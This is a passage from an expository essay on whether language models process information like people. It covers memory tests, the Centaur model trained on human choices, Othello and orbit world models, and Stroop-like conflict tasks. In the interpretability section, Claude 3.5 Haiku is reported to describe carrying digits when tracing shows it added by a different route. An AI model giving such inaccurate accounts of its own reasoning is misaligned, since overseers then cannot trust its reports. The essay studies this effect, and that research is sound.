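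If Michaelov and Levy are right, the falling curve is weaker evidence than it first seems. Larger models may be getting better at using context in ways that people also use it, but people do this too late to affect where their eyes move next. The success of early layers would be equally modest evidence of human-like thought, because a simple table of word pairs has the same main strength.

Kuribayashi and colleagues also found that slower human responses, such as a brain signal that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, matched later model layers better. This hints that some stages of processing come in the same order in people and models. However, the pattern didn't clearly extend to other measures, such as how long people look at a word the second time. Testing whether the stages serve the same function would require changing a layer and checking how the later ones respond.

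### Memory tests from psychology

Reading times measure memory only indirectly. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), Wang, Tomlin and colleagues gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks included repeating digits, recognising words seen earlier, retelling a story and answering questions about a map after it had disappeared.

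The models had near-perfect recall. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model could repeat up to twenty. Telling a model to act as a participant in a psychology experiment did not change its digit recall. Adding a reminder that people have limited memory made recall more humanlike in a few models on that task and in most models when retelling stories, but it had little effect overall.

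These models are finished assistants, and their later training rewards correct answers. A base model continuing the transcript of a memory experiment might imitate human forgetting better. The result is still a reason to be cautious about using assistants in place of students or customers.

A memory bottleneck worked much better. The model reads the material, writes notes into a store with only four slots, and then answers using only the notes. The store has four slots because psychologists often estimate that people can hold about four chunks of information in mind. The researchers rated how closely the spread of a model's scores matched the spread of people's, with 1 for a perfect match. On digit recall, the bottleneck raised this rating by as much as 0.61. On questions about a factual passage, it was less reliable, adding 0.29 for one small Llama model and nothing for Claude Opus 4.6.

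The model can't recall what it didn't write down because the researchers built in that limit, not because the model learned it from human text.

The models with more human-like scores still forgot in different ways from people, which the average scores alone don't show. When people got a sequence wrong, their answer had the right number of digits 55 per cent of the time. Models reminded of human limits gave the right number 87 per cent of the time, typically with one or two wrong digits in the middle. Models with the bottleneck often gave only the start of the sequence. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71 per cent of the time, the reminded models 56 per cent, and the models with the bottleneck 94 per cent.

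Showing GPT-5.4 the full results of five people on the same task made its scores more like people's. Showing it results from a different memory task barely helped. The model seems to have copied the pattern in the results it was shown without inferring how people's memory would behave on a different task.

Memory also isn't linked to other abilities in models as it is in people. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, found that six open models could repeat 50 digits almost without error, but their success rates at reversing 15 digits ranged from 0 to 83 per cent. All six did worse than people at sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. People with better working memory tend to do better at such tasks, but the researchers found no similar link in the models. Newer models may well sort cards better, but that alone wouldn't show that they do it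 as people do.

### When a model and a person make the same mistake

Some of a model's mistakes look human. In faul_sname's Python session, a and b swapped values to become 5 and 3, and text-davinci-003 then gave 1.0 for a / b. It had just multiplied the two correctly, but their product is 15 with or without the swap, so that answer doesn't show whether the model had tracked the swap.

Later in the session, faul_sname asked for a, and the model correctly gave 5 but then answered 1.0 to the same division again. It got the division right only after it had also given b as 3, which put both current values in the text. To faul_sname, this looked like a careless person noticing a slip. Since training doesn't reward such slips, the mistake must come from the model's own limits, which on this reading resemble people's.

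Max H's alternative is that the task is ill-defined and skill is roughly equal. This explains the repeated 1.0 quite well, because a sensible reader who has seen Python give a wrong answer might expect the same wrong answer again. But it can't explain the first 1.0, because everything before it was consistent and the division had a definite answer.

That first mistake may just mean that the task was hard. The network had to apply the swap and do the division before producing the first token of its answer, and printing the values left it with less to do. A person working in their head would also benefit from seeing the values written down, though the limit on a person's memory may have a different cause.

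Similar error rates can't establish that a model thinks like a person. If each gets 80 per cent of problems right, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of them. Agreement has to exceed that level, and the two should also tend to give the same wrong answers. Even then, they may agree only because some problems are harder for almost any system.

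A better experiment would give people and models many Python sessions in which every question has a right answer. Researchers could vary the number of swaps, how far back the last one was, and whether the current values appear on the page. They could also ask for a and b separately. A person who answers 0.6 because they missed the swap should also think a is 3, whereas text-davinci-003 gave 5 for a and still got the division wrong.

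The experiment would need a control network of the same design, trained only on sessions generated by a computer. If the control made the same mistakes as people, human text couldn't be the cause, and the task or the network's design would be a more likely explanation. If the model trained on human text shared people's particular wrong answers more often than the control did, and each change to the sessions affected the model's mistakes and people's in the same way, that would be good evidence for a shared process. If the resemblance disappeared once every question had a right answer, Max H's explanation would be better.

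## Testing models trained on human choices

Web text rarely records what its writers knew or saw while they wrote, but a psychology experiment records what each participant was told, what appeared on each trial, what they chose and what happened next. A model trained on these records has less to infer, and researchers can test it on participants who were not in its training data.

The best-known model trained on human choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. It had a mixed reception, and O'Grady (2025) reported in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* that several cognitive scientists doubted whether it mimics human thought processes or would generalise.

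### How Centaur learned from experiments

The team rewrote 160 experiments as text, with one transcript for everything a participant did in a session. In a typical experiment, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees how many points each choice earns. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people.

The researchers built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They kept those weights fixed and trained a small set of extra ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number, for about five days on a single processor. The training was ordinary next-token prediction, except that the loss counted only the tokens that recorded a participant's choice, not those in the instructions or payouts.

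### Predicting the next choice

For the main test, the team trained Centaur on the choices of 90 per cent of the participants and had it predict those of the rest. They calculated the loss with natural logarithms, so guessing evenly between two options gives 0.69. They compared Centaur with Llama before the extra training and with models that psychologists had built for particular kinds of task.

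| What the models had to predict | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A task with three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur's loss of 0.44 is what a model would get by giving every choice people made a probability of 64 per cent. The specialised models' 0.56 corresponds to 57 per cent. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment, though the comparison slightly favoured it. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists usually fit the specialised models to each participant separately, whereas here each model used one set of parameter values for all participants. Centaur, however, could pick up each person's habits from their earlier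 choices.

The familiar task with a new story is the two-step task. A player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other ship's planet three times in ten. The player then picks one of two aliens on that planet, who may have treasure. If a ship goes to the other ship's planet and the player finds treasure there, a player who repeats whatever led to treasure will pick the same ship again, while a player who plans will pick the other ship, because it usually goes to that planet. People do some of each. Centaur's training data had only the spaceship version, and the new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets.

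Changing the story leaves the problem the same, so success on that test mainly shows that Centaur wasn't tied to particular words. The task with three machines differs slightly more from the training tasks, although Psych-101 included tasks with two machines and with more than three. Logical reasoning was a new subject for Centaur, and the extra training raised the typical probability it gave to people's actual answers from about 15 per cent to 19.

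Binz and colleagues also tried to predict how long people took to respond. By Hick's law, people are slower when they are less certain what to choose. A regression based on how evenly Centaur spread its probabilities accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in response times, compared with 75 per cent for Llama and 77 for the specialised models. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that this adds little, because the spread is calculated from the same choice probabilities that Centaur was trained to get right. They seem to be correct, and the regression uses that spread as a stand-in for time, much as studies of reading times use surprisal.

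### Letting Centaur make its own choices

All these scores come from one-step prediction, and a very poor model of a person can do well at that. Suppose somebody chooses the left machine 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and chooses the right machine for the remaining 45 trials. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first. If the same rule generated the choices itself, starting with the left machine, it would choose left on every trial.

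Binz and colleagues ran Centaur open-loop, feeding its own choices back to it, in three experiments. On the horizon task, which has two slot machines, it averaged 54.12 points to people's 52.78, and it was about as inclined as people to explore the machine it knew less about. On the two-step task, some runs repeated choices that had been rewarded, some planned ahead and some did both, in roughly the same proportions as people. In the third experiment, Centaur predicted other players' moves in simple economic games. Like the human participants, it predicted people's moves much more accurately (64 per cent right) than those of artificial agents (35 per cent).

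Namazova and colleagues ran similar tests and were much less impressed. In their first task, one machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the rates swap after fifty trials. Centaur had a lower one-step loss than Llama. But when each model made its own choices, Llama's switch to the other machine was closer to the data, and in some runs Centaur never switched. The data came from a simple learning program, not people, so this result is stronger evidence of the gap between prediction and simulation than of how human Centaur is.

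Their second task was the horizon task again, this time with human data. Players make four choices as instructed, then have either one free choice or six. People with six free choices try the machine that looks worse more often than people with one, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Namazova and colleagues found no such effect in Centaur's runs, which contradicts what Binz and colleagues reported. The two teams used different measures, and similar total scores can come from different patterns of choice, but they can't both be right about whether Centaur explores as people do.

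The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Players must work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur persisted with old rules and abandoned correct ones substantially more often than people did. A specialised model was better than Centaur at both predicting people's choices and producing similar ones.

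This matters for one of the main uses that Binz and colleagues propose for Centaur, which is trying out an experiment on the model before recruiting anyone. The experimenter wants to know whether people will show a certain effect, but there are no human choices yet to guide the model's predictions.

### Whether Centaur uses the task

People tend to repeat their choices, so a model could predict many of them without using information about the experiment. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) tested this by separating the task from the history of choices. Centaur still beat specialised models when the researchers gave it no task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when the researchers removed the earlier choices.

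Liu and Ding, at Zhejiang University, replaced the instructions in four experiments with misleading ones, and Centaur gave much the same answers as before. A person told to press the same key every time would presumably do so, but Centaur was predicting from transcripts that still contained the choices of people who had been following the original instructions. If a transcript shows someone ignoring an instruction forty times, the model should predict that they will ignore it again. It would be fairer to test Centaur on the first trial, or in an open-loop run with no human choices in the transcript.

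Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the shortcut idea more widely. They trained their own, smaller models on Psych-101, then removed information from the transcripts of 27 experiments a piece at a time. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

retention = (loss from guessing − loss with information removed) / (loss from guessing − original loss)

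Suppose a model choosing between two options has a loss of 0.45 on the full transcript and 0.49 without the instructions. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.69, so the model's retention is (0.69 − 0.49) / (0.69 − 0.45) = 0.83, meaning it keeps 83 per cent of its advantage over guessing.

When Oh and Gobet removed the instructions, retention averaged 0.84 across eight models, so Liu and Ding were right that the instructions matter little. Perhaps the trials make the task clear. But when Oh and Gobet also replaced what participants had seen and won with vague phrases such as "some points", retention fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing. With only the earlier choices left, it was −0.26. However, Xie and Zhu's result held up on two tasks that both pairs of researchers had examined.

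In another test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials. This barely changed the predictions in an experiment where people picked the odd one out of three unrelated objects and the order of trials carried no information. The predictions did change, as they should, in an experiment where each offer of money depended on the previous answer.

These models depend on what happened in each trial. None of them was Centaur itself, and some of the drop may have come from confusion, because they had never seen the vague phrases in training. Even so, a model that only continued patterns of choices would be unlikely to behave like this.

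### Limits that people have

Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that nobody had tested Centaur severely, and that simple changes to an experiment make it behave in wildly implausible ways. It could recall as many as 256 digits, while people manage about seven, and it could be prompted to give reaction times of 1 millisecond.

Training Centaur on ten million human choices evidently didn't remove the near-perfect recall that general models have. Training pushes a model to forget only where forgetting lowers the loss. Its reaction times are a stranger case, because they are only numbers it writes down, but Pylyshyn's test of whether a limit belongs to the basic machinery still applies. No instruction can make a person react in a millisecond, so if Centaur's reaction times drop that low on request, they aren't evidence of a limit in its machinery.

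Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, make this complaint more generally. A serious theory of memory rules out some patterns of behavior. For example, no existing theory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or people to remember long lists better than short ones. If Psych-101 had recorded people like that, the same training would probably have produced a good model of them. Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur is a step towards a "unified model of behavior *sans* cognition".

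They also point out that Centaur reads a description of each experiment, whereas many participants saw pictures or had to respond under time pressure. Nobody has given people the text versions, so we don't know whether they would make the same choices.

### The match with brain activity

Binz and colleagues also tried to predict human brain activity from Centaur's internal activity. They used brain scans of 94 people, each making 300 choices in the two-step task, and predicted the activity in each brain region from weighted sums of the model's internal activity. Centaur's activity gave better predictions than Llama's, although Centaur had never been trained on brain data. For scans of five people reading short sentences, the correlation was only 0.007 higher with Centaur on average, and no single layer showed a statistically significant gain.

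The gain on the two-step task is real but has an ordinary explanation. A person's brain activity during the task depends partly on what they have just chosen and won, and Centaur had learned to track the same events because they help predict the next choice. Two systems can both track rewards but use them quite differently.

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that such a match proves little. They gave general language models, with no special training, an example of brain activity in 14 regions and had them write out numbers for each region while playing the two-step task. They report that these numbers can correlate highly with real scans. But the example already showed what a typical pattern looks like, so the models may have needed to infer little. The test is a good warning about correlations, but it differs too much from Binz and colleagues' method to overturn their result.

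### Whether prediction explains anything

Da Pelo and colleagues also gave Centaur a cognitive plausibility score of 0.42 out of 1. Half of the score depends on whether a model has the mechanisms that theories attribute to people. For the two-step task, they looked for learning from each reward as it arrives, planning based on where each ship usually goes, holding information between steps, and limited memory. They credited Centaur only with holding information, so it scored 0.17 for mechanism, compared with 0.96 for matching human performance.

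The zero for planning is debatable. Da Pelo and colleagues gave it because Centaur calculates its probabilities in one pass through the network, without an explicit representation of where the ships go. They inferred this from the network's design, but a network can learn such representations without anyone building them in, as small transformers do with belief states. Somebody would have to examine Centaur's internal activity to find out whether it has.

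They also argue that general models can match people's choices nearly as well as Centaur does. They gave five such models information about the rewards in the two-step task and estimated losses of 0.54 to 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51. But when they withheld the reward for the current trial from two of the models, the losses rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as guessing. Much of the fit therefore came from the information they had supplied.

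Bowers and colleagues' last objection is harder to answer. They ask what psychologists would have learned even if Centaur behaved exactly like a person. Binz and colleagues had already given one example of what they could learn. In an experiment, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each one positively. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating only to break a tie. This rule fitted the choices better than the rules in the original study but not nearly as well as Centaur did.

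The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't. In all of them, people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. So the team replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of following the majority and trusting the best expert, and the new rule fitted as well as Centaur. Psychologists can read this rule, question it and test it on other people. Comparing the first rule with Centaur revealed that the rule had missed something predictable. Oh and Gobet recommend using such models in this way, to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable. A model can be useful for this without working like a mind.

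### Newer data and smaller models

The closest thing to a reply from Centaur's makers is *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). It introduces Psych-201, a collection of nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. On experiments that Centaur hadn't trained on, its extra training improved its predictions by a Cohen's d of 0.28. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (how much individual results vary). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

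The gain is modest, but it is evidence that Centaur learned something that carries over to new experiments. It doesn't resolve Namazova and colleagues' objection, because it is another one-step score. It also doesn't address the complaint that prediction isn't explanation.

Binz and colleagues also found that turning a base model into an assistant usually makes it worse at predicting people. On the same scale, fit fell by an average of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting choices. The improvement in newer base models contrasts with the results for reading times, which larger base models had often predicted worse.

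Assistants give less varied answers than base models, but this can't fully explain why they predict people's choices less well, because their single most likely answer also matched people's answers less often. The decline was greatest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites those biases.

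Many researchers try to make an assistant more human by describing the person it should imitate. Binz and colleagues tried this with details such as age, gender, nationality and education, but the details made almost no difference to how well the models predicted each person. This suggests that such descriptions do little to help a model stand in for a particular customer or voter, although they may still help it reproduce the answers of a whole population.

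A model's size matters less for familiar experiments than for unfamiliar ones. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models on Psych-101, and one with 0.6 billion weights, less than a hundredth of Centaur's number, predicted new participants' choices as well as Centaur did. Eight comparable models differed by only 0.03 in loss on familiar experiments, but by 0.24 on 18 experiments from outside the training data, where the larger ones did better. Only three of the fourteen beat a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and no training on psychology experiments. For an experiment unlike any in Psych-101, what a model learned from general text may matter more than what it learned from the dataset's ten million choices.

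### How people and agents go about a task

Researchers can compare how two systems do a task even when their scores are the same. *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on 30 short tasks, most of them standard in psychology. It uses results from 97 people and 150 runs by AI agents, 50 each from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company that sells human verification, so they have a commercial interest in telling people and machines apart. Two of the authors also helped create Centaur.

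The researchers calculated an overall score for each run, along with what they call process features. In a gambling task, for example, one feature is how often a player repeats a choice that has just paid off. They then trained a classifier to tell people from agents, using either the scores or the features.

They report the classifier's success as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen person as more likely to be human than a randomly chosen agent. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

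On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's, but the agents behaved differently while doing the tasks. On those tasks, the classifier had an average AUC of 0.55 when it used the scores, barely better than guessing, and 0.88 when it used the process features.

Calling these features "process" is slightly overstated, though, because they are still behaviour, recorded in finer detail. They are evidence about the second criterion, the same errors and limits, but not direct evidence about the steps inside a model. Some of the differences may come from the setup, because the agents received screenshots while people watched a live screen. It would also help to know how well the same classifier could distinguish between groups of people, such as students and pensioners.

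Centaur accepts only text, so Rmus and colleagues could compare it with the agents on only three tasks. For each feature, they calculated the absolute value of Cohen's d between the model and people, then averaged these values. For example, if people repeat a winning choice 60 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a model with the same standard deviation and an average of 70 per cent has a d of 0.5 for that feature.

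Centaur's average distance from people was 0.44, compared with 1.07 for Gemini, 1.36 for GPT-5 and 1.65 for Claude. Training on human choices had apparently made Centaur play more like people, as well as predict their choices better. Claude's high average came mostly from one gambling task, where its distance was 3.32. On card sorting, Claude was closer to people than Centaur was (0.48 against 0.76), which fits with the trouble Namazova and colleagues had found on that task. A small Qwen model with no special training averaged 0.86, closer to people than Gemini, GPT-5 or Claude, all of which are much more capable.

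The researchers then trained other models on the three tasks themselves. Training on people's individual choices gave an average distance of 0.40, about the same as Centaur's. Training directly on the process features reduced it to 0.22. But the distance was about 0.36 on features of the same tasks that the researchers had left out of the training, hardly better than the 0.38 from training on choices alone. It was 0.66 on a task the models had not been trained on, compared with 0.62 for training on choices. If the training had taught the models the human process behind those features, the other features should have been more human as well.

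## Looking inside the model

Even with the most detailed record of behaviour, researchers have to guess at the steps that produced it. With a language model, they can change the network's internal activity and see what happens to the output. They can also compare that activity with recordings from human brains, but this is a much less direct way to compare the methods that models and people use.

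### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small assistant that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds numbers. Haiku adds differently from both Column, the program that carries, and Table, the program that looks up stored answers.

A single unit in a network usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement network to reproduce most of Claude's activity using 30 million units, called features, that are more selective. One feature, for example, becomes active when the text calls for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. For a given prompt, the researchers graphed how features raised or lowered each other's activity on the way to the answer. The graph describes the replacement network, so they checked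 such graphs by changing the same features in Claude itself.

For 36 + 59, the graph contains two routes that run side by side:

1. On the rough route, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That one feeds a feature for a sum near 92.
2. On the exact route, features for the last digits, 6 and 9, feed the lookup feature for that pair, which feeds a feature for a sum that ends in 5.
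3. The two routes combine. Only one number within five of 92 ends in 5, and Claude answers 95.

No step carries a 1, but when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same two routes.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because Claude learned to describe addition by predicting how people describe it, but learned to add through whatever changes to its weights improved its answers. Carrying is about as well documented as any mental procedure, so this is a clear case of a model learning the record of a process without using the process. People also invent steps after the fact, so the false description doesn't by itself make Claude unlike us.

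The two methods could produce the same mistake. If the rough route estimated 84, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is also what Column gives for 36 + 59 when it drops its carry. Only a longer test would tell them apart, because a bad estimate could also cause errors in sums that need no carry, and could make an answer too high or too low.

Like many people, Claude has memorised the sums of single digits, and it uses them for part of the calculation. The feature that looks up the sum of 6 and 9 also becomes active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example is a citation of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude has to predict the year of volume 36. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998.

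Other traces look more like what a person would do. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for Californian ones, it answered Sacramento. Alongside these two steps, Claude also used a direct association between Dallas and Austin. When it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" became active before it began the second line, and suppressing them changed how that line ended. The researchers found such planning in about half the poems they examined.

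These examples are hand-picked successes. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The original graphs also leave out the computations that determine which earlier words the network attends to, according to a later post on Anthropic's research site, Transformer Circuits Thread. Because Claude 3.5 Haiku is a finished assistant, these graphs can't show how much of the model's approach came from predicting text and how much from later training.

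Another approach is to translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic describes training Claude to do this for its own activity. Such translations may help spot a hidden plan, but they fall far short of listing the network's steps.

### A board learned from lists of moves

People add in several ways, so it is somewhat unclear which human process the model should have learned. Games and physics are clearer cases because researchers can write the process that generates the data and know exactly what it contains.

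In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello, a game on an eight-by-eight board in which players trap and flip each other's discs. They generated 20 million games of random legal moves and wrote each one as a list of squares. Then they trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move. Its training data did not include the rules or an image of the board, and nothing in the data indicated that one square was next to another.

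Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. When they tested it on games that began with the fourth, its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

The researchers then looked for the board with probes, which are small programs trained to read something off a network's activity. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white. Those that used simple weighted sums got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong. A slightly more complex probe, itself a small network, got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong, but about 25 per cent when applied to an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. Training had therefore made the board much easier to recover. In some of the belief-state experiments, an untrained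 network's performance had cast doubt on whether training made a similar difference.

A probe that is itself a network might work out the board from a list of moves, so Li and colleagues also edited the model's activity. They picked a square and adjusted the activity until the probe's output for that square changed to the other colour. They repeated the change in each later layer, because information about the real board would otherwise re-enter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that the model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

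*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why the simple probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so no fixed weighted sum for "black" can work on both. After relabelling the squares this way, researchers could use weighted sums to read and edit the network's representation of the board. The network's labels arguably suit the task better than "black" and "white", because they make the rules for a legal move the same for both players. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and concluded that all seven learn the board's layout.

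This is the best evidence that predicting a process's outputs can make a network represent a hidden part of that process and use it. But the board is unusually easy to recover because the moves so far determine it completely, whereas many different moods or reasons could fit the same page of writing. The board is also part of the world the players see, like the frost and beans in the farmer's diary, rather than part of their thinking. Li and colleagues trained another copy on championship games, where experts were trying to win, and could also recover the board from it, though somewhat less accurately. They did not look for the experts' plans.

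### Orbits without gravity

A network may hold the right information for its training task but make little use of it on other tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving trained networks new tasks and studying how they generalised from a few examples.

In the Othello test, the researchers randomly assigned each board position a label of 0 or 1, trained a network on the labels for a small set of games, and had it label others. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and a network that used the board position should give the same label to all games that reach it. On the researchers' measure of this consistency, where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 and one without that training scored 0.708.

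The trained network was also more likely to confuse different positions, particularly those that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained networks of another design to draw the whole board, the networks often got discs wrong but still drew a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. Training on prediction had rewarded knowledge of the board only as far as it affected the next move.

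This result is consistent with the editing experiments. Changing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board shows that the network uses it to choose moves, whereas Vafa and colleagues measured what the network relies on when it learns a different task. Their test is more relevant to whether a model will behave sensibly in situations its training text never covered.

Their main experiment was about planets. Johannes Kepler found in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, and could predict their positions very well without knowing why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that weakens with the square of the distance from the sun. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to continue them. Its predictions were almost perfect, with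 an R² above 0.9999.

They then trained the same network to output the force on each planet. It did badly, even after they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system as examples. On a larger set of solar systems, they searched for the formula that best summarised the network's answers. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample the search returned cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance, and for each of four other samples it returned a different, equally meaningless formula. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

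That comparison somewhat favored the second model. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, and a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the transformer had little chance of working out m₂ from positions alone. This doesn't obviously explain why its answers also didn't follow the inverse-square pattern.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) helped explain the failure. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring bins were no more related than any other two. The network never fully learned which bins were close together, and without accurate distances it couldn't have computed a force that depends on distance.

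Liu and colleagues gave their transformers ordinary numerical coordinates instead, and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. These networks learned to predict as Kepler would have, fitting an ellipse to all the past positions and continuing along it. To get Newton's method, the researchers had to shorten the networks' memory. Over a short time step Δt, the sun's pull gives the next position r approximately as

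r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² × GM × r(t)/|r(t)|³

The first two terms on the right continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends its path towards the sun, with GM as the strength of the sun's attraction. The equation uses only the current position and the one before it. When the networks had access to only the most recent positions, they developed internal representations of the force.

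A network trained on the same orbits can learn either method, depending on how much of the past it is given. The planet has no record of its old positions and follows the local rule. A predictor with a long memory can do very well without that rule, much as a language model with near-perfect recall can predict forgetful people without forgetting anything. Liu and colleagues knew which restriction to impose because Newton had already solved the problem. Nobody has a comparable theory of how people think that engineers could use to decide how to restrict a language model.

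### Habit against instruction

Some researchers believe that prediction leads to human-like mechanisms more often than these examples suggest. Richard Lewis and Chandra Sripada, cognitive scientists at the University of Michigan, have compared networks with people on memory and self-control. According to the university's account, *What AI is teaching us about the human mind* (Sutton), Lewis's group found that the way a transformer internally retrieves earlier words predicts how long readers look at a word, even though nobody had trained the network to match readers. *Signatures of human-like processing* (2025) also found that measures taken layer by layer predict human processing better than measures from the final layer, though larger models weren't always more human-like.

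Sripada's evidence comes from a version of the Stroop task. In the original task, people see a word such as "red" printed in blue ink and have to name the ink color. Reading is a stronger habit than naming colors, so people are slower and make more mistakes when the word and the ink color conflict. Psychologists describe this as automatic processing competing with controlled processing, which is slower and lets people follow the instructions.

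Sripada described his group's experiment in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (Carroll, 2026). The model is told that a crayon is red and then completes a sentence about its colour. It usually repeats "red". The researchers then add a rule at the start of the prompt that swaps red and blue, so the model has to override its usual response to follow the rule.

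The network reportedly has separate pathways for the habit and the rule. Further training that strengthened the habit had the expected effect on the conflict. Making the rule very long weakened rule-following and hurt performance only where rule and habit disagreed, much as extra mental load does in people. The model also resembled people in that what happened on one trial changed how much a conflict interfered on the next.

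The model was Gemma 2B, a small base model, so reinforcement learning can't have produced these results. Sripada says he would once have attributed the two kinds of processing to evolution, but now thinks that prediction alone can produce them. The interventions support his case more strongly than similar scores would. Still, any system with a strong habit and a weaker ability to follow new rules would probably struggle when the two conflict. The human pattern may be typical of such systems, in which case the model and the brain could share a broad organisation and little else.

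Imitation is another possibility. Jake Russin, a researcher at Brown University, told the student newspaper The Brown Daily Herald that it is hard to know whether human-like behaviour reflects shared principles or a model that has learned to copy people (*LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*, 2026). Imitation seems less likely here than in most experiments, because few people write down their answers to puzzles about relabelled crayons.

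Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, asked 40 people and 15 models to sort words into living and nonliving things, showing each word four times with other words in between. People took 648 milliseconds on average the first time and 539 the fourth, and the benefit faded as the gap between showings grew. Repetition helped base models just as much after fifteen intervening words as after one. In models trained to follow instructions, the benefit generally faded as it did in people, but repetition made the largest one's answers worse, which never happened with people.

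Ren and Wang then disabled the parts of the network that use a word's earlier occurrences. This sharply reduced the benefit in base models only, so the two kinds of model seem to handle repetition differently, and neither matches people. Their results also don't fit easily with Sripada's, because they found mainly automatic processing in base models, while he found both kinds of processing in one base model. The tasks differ enough that both findings could be right.

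Models may also stop resembling people in longer tasks. Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* reports that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 fell to near-zero accuracy on long lists of colour words printed in conflicting colours, while people stayed accurate. Newer models may do better, but a theory of human cognitive control still has to explain why people stay accurate on long lists.

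### Predicting brain activity from a model

Sripada plans to scan people's brains while they do conflict tasks and compare the scans with the model's activity. Other researchers have made such comparisons for years in studies of language, usually with an encoding model, which predicts a brain signal from a description of what a person is reading or hearing.

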